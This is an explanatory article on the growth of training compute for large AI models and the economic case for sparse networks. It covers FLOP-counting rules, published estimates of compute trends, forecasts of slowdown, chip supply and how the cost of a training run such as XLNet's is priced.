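# The rising compute cost of training the largest neural networks, and the case for sparse models

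## The argument from rising cost to sparse networks

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers set these numbers by running the network on many examples and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. This process is called training, and carrying it out once from start to finish is a training run. Bigger networks trained on more data tend to do better, but both changes require more arithmetic and therefore more spending on chips.

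Most early networks were dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every input. A sparse network skips much of that computation, either because many of its weights are zero or because it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of input. If the skipped computation contributes little, a sparse network might do as well as a dense one for less money.

### The argument of 2020

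In April 2020, Sun, Qin and colleagues at DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, made that case in economic terms in *Computation on Sparse Neural Networks*. They began by observing that once researchers have a promising design, they look for the largest version they can pay for and use. Training was no longer a burden for networks that sort single images into categories. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, took five to six days to train on two graphics chips, and a later group cut the training of a more modern image network to two minutes. Training was still a burden for language models. The largest one the paper mentions, a version of GPT-2 with 8 billion weights, took 512 chips to train. Their argument from there has five steps.

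1. The computation that goes into training the largest models has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.
2. A single training run is already expensive. One run of XLNet, a language model, costs as much as $60,000 on chips rented from Google.
3. Only affluent institutions can therefore afford to search for better models, and only where they expect a high reward.
4. The growth can probably continue as a matter of technology, but it is unlikely to continue as a matter of economics.
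5. Researchers should therefore look for cheaper methods, and a promising one is to put zeros into the network and skip the arithmetic on them.

The doubling time comes from an analysis by the AI company OpenAI. The XLNet price comes from an article by the outlet Synced, though the paper's reference list credits that article to OpenAI.

These figures are from 2020 and don't describe the present. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, reported that as of November 2026 the compute used to train frontier language models was growing fivefold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months. A frontier model is one of the few trained with the most compute at the time of its release. The cost of training these models was growing 3.5-fold a year.

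The last step also does not strictly follow, because sparsity may not be the remedy even if growth in compute must stop. Sun and colleagues called it only "a promising direction" and mentioned others, including quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, and factoring large tables of weights into smaller ones. A year later, *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, gave much the same economic reason for studying sparse training, citing language models that by then might cost millions of dollars each to train.

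### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The common kinds are GPUs, which began as graphics chips, and Google's TPUs. Text enters a language model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able".

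For language models a short rule connects these quantities:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the network uses for one token), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which stated it for dense networks, where every parameter is active.

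The 6 comes from counting the operations needed to process one token in one layer of the network. Suppose the layer turns P input numbers into M output numbers. It has P × M parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To produce one output, the chip multiplies each of the P inputs by its parameter and adds up the products. This takes P multiplications and about P additions, so all M outputs take 2 × P × M FLOP, or two per parameter. Using a trained model requires only this calculation, called the forward pass.

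Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that this requires two more calculations in every layer, each as large as the forward one. The first gives the derivative of the error with respect to each parameter, which shows which way to adjust it. The second gives the derivative with respect to each of the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so their derivatives are needed to correct that layer. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOP per parameter and the forward pass takes two, for a total of six.

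A layer with 3 inputs and 2 outputs has 6 parameters. Training it on one token takes 12 FLOP in the forward pass and 24 in the backward pass, so a thousand tokens take 36,000 FLOP. By the same calculation, training a small language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The V100, a GPU in common use in 2020, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. No training run keeps a chip at its peak, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. At 30%, a single V100 would finish this run in about 37 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run in its summary of known runs, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four million times as much as the small model.

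For a sparse network, the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Chinese language model with 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. The formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³), or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every token had passed through every parameter, the figure would have been 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 31 times as much. The saving from sparsity should be measured against the dense network that matches Kimi K2's quality with the least training compute. That network might have far fewer than a trillion parameters, so the saving could be well below 31-fold.

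The rule is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, uses a constant between 5 and 8, depending on the network's design. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies networks that send each token through the same layers several times, counts a parameter once for every use. The rule's largest omission is usually attention, the step that compares each token with the others in its passage. These comparisons require FLOP but involve no parameters of their own. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, left them out because they typically came to less than 10% of the total. Their share grows with the length of the passage. For a network of standard proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of their FLOP to the rest as the passage length in tokens divided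 by eight times the network's width (how many numbers it carries per token). At a width of 8,192, the comparisons add an eighth to the other FLOP for passages of 8,192 tokens and double the total for passages of about 65,000.

### What the compute buys

Developers pay for this arithmetic to lower the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from model size, the amount of data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between under a thousand and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When they split compute optimally between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05.

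The exponent is small, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11% (10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2²⁰), if the curve held that far. Each further cut of the same percentage multiplies the compute by the same factor, which is a large part of why training bills rise so fast. In these terms, the hope is that sparse networks will reach a given loss with fewer FLOP than dense ones.

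### Three places to be sparse

Developers can make the weights sparse by setting some of them to zero and skipping the multiplications that would use them. They can make whole blocks of the network sparse by building many parallel blocks, called experts, and adding a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This design is called a mixture of experts. They can also make attention sparse by comparing each token with only some of the earlier tokens.

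Zero weights and idle experts both reduce N in the formula. Sparse attention leaves N unchanged but reduces the cost that the formula omits. It helps most with long texts, because the work in standard attention grows faster than the text. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that doubling the text quadruples this work.

Sun and colleagues classified sparsity a little differently. They separated "static" sparsity, where the zero weights stay fixed after training, from "dynamic" sparsity, where the skipped arithmetic varies with the input, and briefly treated mixtures of experts as a third kind. They placed their hopes mainly in zero weights. The large open models of 2026 are mostly sparse in their blocks. In Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%, according to its developers' announcement (Kimi, 2026). Yicai Global's *Moonshot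 AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, or 3.7%. The two shares differ because some parts of the network, including attention, work on every token, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, has a similar share of active parameters to Kimi K3. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 49 billion active out of 1.6 trillion, or 3.1%.

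### Evidence that would test each premise

Estimating the doubling time (premise 1) requires a dated list of large models with the training compute of each. The models must be chosen carefully, because small errors in the doubling time lead to enormous errors in projected compute over several years. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold in a year and about 2.4 million-fold in six years. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, it grows about 16,000-fold in six years.

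Checking the price of a run (premise 2) requires knowing which chips the developer used, for how long, and at what price per hour. For the same run, a cloud provider's rental price can differ considerably from the amortised cost to a company that owns its chips, which is the share of the purchase price that the run uses up plus the cost of its energy. XLNet is only one model, so its price cannot represent the price of training at the frontier, then or now.

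The price of one run does not show that only rich institutions can search for better models (premise 3), because a search consists of many runs. A hundred runs at the XLNet price would come to $6 million, but a team that can tell good designs from bad ones on small networks may need only one run at full size. The relevant measure is research compute, which is all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, failed runs and the final run. Companies seldom publish this figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five leading developers, split into research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates cover only rich developers, while the premise is equally about what a university group or a small company can still do.

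The economic limit (premise 4) is harder to assess, because Sun and colleagues gave neither a ceiling nor a date. The natural evidence would be a comparison of spending on training with the revenue and investment that pay for it. Growth has slowed since 2020 but has not stopped, so a reader who took the premise to mean that the end was near would have been wrong. There may still be a limit. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which they cannot keep doing once they hold most of it. Their growth would then depend on the production of new chips and data centres, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's dashboard nonetheless shows present trends continuing through 2030.

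The basic test of the proposed remedy (premise 5) is to train a sparse and a dense network with the same number of FLOP and compare their losses. A lower loss for the sparse network would not be enough to show that the remedy works, since skipping a multiplication saves money only if the chip finishes sooner. Sun and colleagues wrote that removing 70 to 99% of the weights should in theory speed up the arithmetic 3 to 100 times, but that existing chips are built for dense matrices and may deliver much less.

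The paper starts from the rising cost of training, but most of it is about getting a better model for the same money rather than spending less. It distinguishes networks small enough that every added weight still improves accuracy from networks so large that more weights hardly help. It argues that the networks developers can afford for hard problems are of the first kind, and that in this case a large sparse network, with most of its weights missing, should beat a compact dense one that uses equal FLOP. The evidence given for this claim is one experiment on a small image network. Training a large dense network and then deleting weights, the usual way to make a sparse one, would not help, because the developer would already have paid for the dense run. The paper instead calls for sparse networks that grow from small ones and stay within the budget throughout.

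## Measuring how fast training compute grows

The 3.4-month doubling time behind Sun and colleagues' argument came from a line fitted to 15 systems. Later researchers, with more systems and more years of data, estimated doubling times of about five to ten months. Most of the disagreement comes from which models researchers included and where they started the trend. Errors in the compute estimate for any single model have little effect.

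### Estimating a single run

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", used two methods. One is to count operations, as the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D does for language models. The other starts from the hardware:

**C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation**

The two methods give similar results for AlexNet. Its two graphics chips each had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second and ran for about five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilisation, which gives 2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The other method is to count operations. One forward pass takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion FLOP, and including the backward pass triples this to 4.5 billion. The network was trained on 1.2 million images, each shown 90 times, so the total is about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gap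 was wider for a project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, where the hardware method gave about 40% more than the count. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

Many developers now publish neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. In these cases, Epoch AI has inferred training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads the unknown model's compute off the curve. Its estimate is the median over several tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

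Even errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, which is 18.2 doublings in a little over five years. Getting one of the two systems wrong by a factor of two adds or removes one doubling, which changes the doubling time by about 5%. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error distorts the slope if it changes over time, as happens when estimates assume 33% utilisation throughout a period in which real utilisation was rising.

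### Fitting the line

Anything that grows by a constant factor each year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The analyst therefore fits

**log₁₀ C = a + b × t**

where t is the release date in years. Compute grows 10ᵇ-fold a year, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ b, or about 3.6 ÷ b. To convert a doubling time of m months directly into yearly growth, raise 2 to the power 12/m. For 3.4 months the power is 3.53, hence the 11.5-fold growth a year, and for 5.2 months it is 2.31, hence the fivefold.

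### How the choice of models changes the answer

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 "milestone" systems, chosen mainly for citations, historical importance or advances on the state of the art. They counted only the compute used in each system's final training run. This compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace at which chips improved, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. For a separate group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015, the doubling time was 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). The boundary of this group is debatable because they first picked the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match.

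They also repeated the fit over OpenAI's period. From AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, in December 2017, their larger dataset gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. The doubling time was 4.5 months from December 2017 to February 2022, and 5.7 months for the whole period. OpenAI's end date therefore affected its estimate much more than its small sample did.

Growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the two trend lines do not join up. The first reaches about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of 2017, and the second starts back at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A few enormous game-playing systems from Google's laboratory DeepMind raised the end of the first line, while most developers used far less compute.

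In 2024, with three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* replaced the threshold with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. On this definition, compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a line with a bend fitted the data better, with growth after 2018 slowing to 4.2-fold a year. The 4.2-fold figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold, because they raise the starting point.

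After June 2017, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. If so, the rate does not show that the whole field was speeding up. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 became one of the largest models of any kind.

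Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the training compute of the five largest language models at any time had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its 90% interval is four- to sixfold.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
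| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

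Epoch AI summarised its 2024 results as growth of four- to fivefold a year and checked that range against past models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Growth at that rate would put the largest training run at 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 was among the models used to find the rate. A forecaster in June 2020 would have seen growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates give a range for GPT-4 of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes Epoch AI's estimate but is too wide to be very informative.

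### Running the trends forward to 2026

Extrapolating from 2018 requires a starting point on OpenAI's line. In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that the line stood at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day GPT-3 came out. Working back at the same rate gives about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP at the start of 2018.

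If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the old estimate, it would have doubled 28 times in the eight years to the start of 2026. That is growth of 320 million times, and the largest run would have taken about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the new estimate of 5.2 months, compute would have doubled 18.5 times and grown about 360,000-fold, and the largest run would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the old estimate's prediction is too high by a factor of 3,000 and the new one's by a factor of about three.

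A different starting point would change this considerably. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, some thirty times the trend line's level at the start of 2018. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at the slower rate gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4. The record for a single run actually rose about 3,300-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, doubling roughly every eight months. Starting from GPT-3 instead gives growth of about 4.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months. Both calculations are correct, so a reader who sees only one should ask why it starts where it does.

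### The forecasts that the trend would end

People began to doubt almost at once that the 3.4-month trend would last. OpenAI itself wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and was among the first to argue that it could not last long.

Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. A model on the earlier trend line would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. The trend had broken, as Lyzhov said, but growth continued. GPT-4 appeared less than three years after GPT-3 and used about 67 times as much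 compute, a doubling every 5.6 months. Growth from 2018 to 2021 looked flat partly because it was measured from AlphaGo Zero, which had used far more compute than other models of its time.

Lohn and Musser projected that if the trend continued at constant prices, one training run would cost more than the US gross domestic product by June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, that would happen by May 2027 instead. Chips would run out sooner, because by December 2025 a single model would need every GPU in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might already have done so.

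Later chip sales support Lohn and Musser's chip calculation, which was if anything too generous. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia GPU with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together, those chips would need a little over two years at peak speed to perform 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and nearly eight years at 30% utilisation.

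They also expected the end of the trend to push developers away from sheer scale and towards better algorithms and narrower applications. This part of the forecast looks weaker, because training compute still grew four- or fivefold a year afterwards. The trend itself did end, as they predicted. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest model would have used almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021, but the first model clearly above that level in Epoch AI's estimates is Grok 3, from early 2025.

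Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown around 2018 to the need to build large clusters for training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP. Early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could expand them quickly by using more of it.

### Undisclosed runs and reinforcement learning

The data behind the trend are much poorer for recent models than for early ones. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it gave no figure for eight models. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fourfold range that equals about ten months of growth at the current rate.

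Different methods can also give very different estimates for the same model. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay that uses the size of training clusters, suggests about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the generation of models that includes GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute even harder to count. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, developers have the model attempt many problems and adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judged that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If the two stages use equal compute, a calculation from pretraining tokens alone misses half the total. The hardware method also becomes harder to apply, because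 generating attempts uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI has assumed utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining.

Epoch AI left the AlphaGo systems out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into playing games to generate training data, which was unusual in machine learning. Much of the compute used to train frontier language models now also goes into generating attempts at problems, so the case for excluding AlphaGo is weaker than it was in 2024.

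No public estimate for a 2026 run exceeds the one for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold rate on its November dashboard probably depends mostly on older models. The largest run that the hardware could support is easier to estimate. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a Texas site built for OpenAI, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026, could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, would perform nearly the same amount, 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, in 100 days at 30% utilisation.

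At four- to fivefold growth a year from GPT-3, the largest training run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2026. Enough hardware exists for a run of that size, but developers may not have used it that way, because chips can also go to experiments or to serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4 and reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better despite its larger size.

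### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The hardware formula also shows where growth in compute comes from, since the growth rates of its four terms multiply. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the training run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Together, these rates imply that compute grew 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold measured directly, because developers disclose different details for different models. Utilisation may also have risen about 1.1-fold a year, but figures were available for only 22 models.

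Lohn and Musser pointed out that chip makers had raised performance partly by letting chips work with shorter, less precise numbers. A FLOP in 2026 is often less precise than a FLOP in 2012, so part of the measured growth in compute comes from counting simpler operations.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

The length of training runs for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's fit to 38 models. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because algorithms and chips keep improving during a run and a competitor who starts later can use those improvements.

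A simple model gives the same limit. Suppose a developer has to release a model on a fixed date and trains it for the L years before then, using the algorithms and chips available at the start. If these improve at a combined continuous rate r, the useful work done by the release date is proportional to L × e⁻ʳᴸ. A longer run has more time to train but starts with older algorithms and chips, and the useful work is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

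Epoch AI's central date for reaching this limit is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the limit falls below six months, and if they improve twofold, it is about a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also argues that faster algorithmic progress should lead companies to choose shorter runs. The model's weak spot is its assumption that a run cannot change its hardware or methods after it starts. Epoch AI itself thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through.

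Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the fivefold annual growth of training compute. Once runs stop lengthening, growth will fall to about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers compensate with more chips. Redwood Research estimates 3.5-fold a year by combining growth in spending with growth in compute per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028* finds that the computing power of a frontier training system grows 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. At that pace, compute would double about every six and a half months.

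### The supply of chips

Even the lower rate is faster than the growth of chip production. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

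Training compute for the largest run can grow faster than the supply of chips as long as that run uses a small share of them. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running for nine months at 30% utilisation, could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and this capacity grew 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would halve each year, and the run would need all of the capacity after about eight years. No developer could use every chip in the world for one run, so the practical limit should arrive earlier.

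The computing power a developer can obtain is a closer guide to how fast its training compute can grow. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's stock keeps tripling. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the world's investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year.

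Construction times may slow this growth before then. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer, and that investors unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in steps, checking the revenue from one generation of models before paying for the next. The record for the largest single site shows no such slowdown yet. Epoch AI found that this record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is close to the pace needed for fivefold annual growth in training compute, after accounting for longer training runs.

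## Pricing a single training run

Pricing a training run takes two steps. The analyst works out how many chip-hours the run needs, one chip-hour being one chip running for one hour, and then multiplies by the price of an hour:

**chip-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)**

**cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

The first formula is the hardware method of estimating compute, solved for chip-hours. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP on V100 GPUs, which have a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, a V100 performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 2 million chip-hours. Each extra dollar in the hourly price of a chip adds about $2 million to the cost of the run.

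Published prices for the same training run can differ many times over, usually because they assume different hourly prices for compute. Differences in utilisation and counting errors also contribute.

### Utilisation

A training run's cost is inversely proportional to utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Raising utilisation from 30% to 50% cuts the cost by 40%.

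Most large pretraining runs with published figures achieve between a third and a half of their chips' peak speed. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, ran at 150 trillion FLOP per second on each of its A100 GPUs, or 48% of their peak of 312 trillion. In 2024, Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses 35% for every model.

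Chips fall short of their peak largely because they have to wait for data from memory or other chips. Faster chips make this harder to avoid. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their main memory have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

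A utilisation figure also depends on which peak speed the analyst divides by. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 35% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and dividing by that peak gives a utilisation of 17%. Nvidia's data sheets also often quote speeds for matrices in which half the weights are zero. These speeds are double those for dense matrices and don't apply to ordinary training.

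Running the formula backwards helps check an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This implies 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is higher than any of the figures above. xAI may have used 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Both rest largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

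### What XLNet cost

Sun and colleagues chose XLNet as their example. Pricing its training run does not require an estimate of utilisation, because its developers published the number of chips and the length of the run, but analysts still arrived at very different prices. The first version of the XLNet paper reported training on 512 TPU v3 chips for about 2.5 days. In June 2019 the entrepreneur Elliot Turner calculated from these figures that the run had cost $245,000, and his estimate spread widely on social media.

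Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) explained the mistake. Google charged $8 an hour for a TPU v3 device, which is a board with four chips, but Turner had counted $8 for each chip. The run used 128 boards for 60 hours, so the price was 128 × 60 × $8 = $61,440. The Google researcher James Bradbury got the same answer but added that the developers might have meant 512 cores rather than 512 chips. Each chip has two cores, so that would halve the price to $30,720.

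Sun and colleagues used the corrected figure, rounded to $60,000, but it prices a different run from the one in the final paper. The revised version of *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) describes training on 512 chips for about 5.5 days, with batches of 8,192 passages instead of 2,048. At the same hourly price, this longer run costs $135,168, more than twice the figure in the 2020 argument.

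| What the analyst assumed | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 chips, each at the price of a board, 2.5 days | 30,720 | $8 | $245,760 |
| 512 chips, 5.5 days (revised paper) | 67,584 | $2 | $135,168 |
| 512 chips, 2.5 days | 30,720 | $2 | $61,440 |
| 512 cores, 2.5 days | 15,360 | $2 | $30,720 |
| Google's own cost | – | – | about $10,000 |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 dollars, which is a twenty-fifth of Turner's figure. Turner's mistake about the boards accounts for a factor of four, and the difference between renting chips and owning them accounts for the remaining factor of six.

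### Renting, owning and developing

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out three ways to estimate the cost of a model. The simplest is to multiply the chip-hours used by a cloud provider's price per chip-hour. They used the discounted price for a three-year commitment where they could, because quotes they requested from providers suggested that large customers pay well below the list price.

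Their preferred figure is the amortised cost to a developer that owns its chips. They counted as used up only the value the hardware loses during the run. They started with the price of a chip, multiplied by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiplied again by 1.23 for the network that connects the servers. They then assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve on it, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Hardware one year old is worth 10⁻⁰·¹⁴, or 72%, of what it cost. For a run much shorter than a year, the loss is approximately

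**hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32**

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, the continuous rate of decline. The energy bill comes on top. It is the product of the chip-hours, the maximum power of the hardware, the share of that power it draws on average (75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity.

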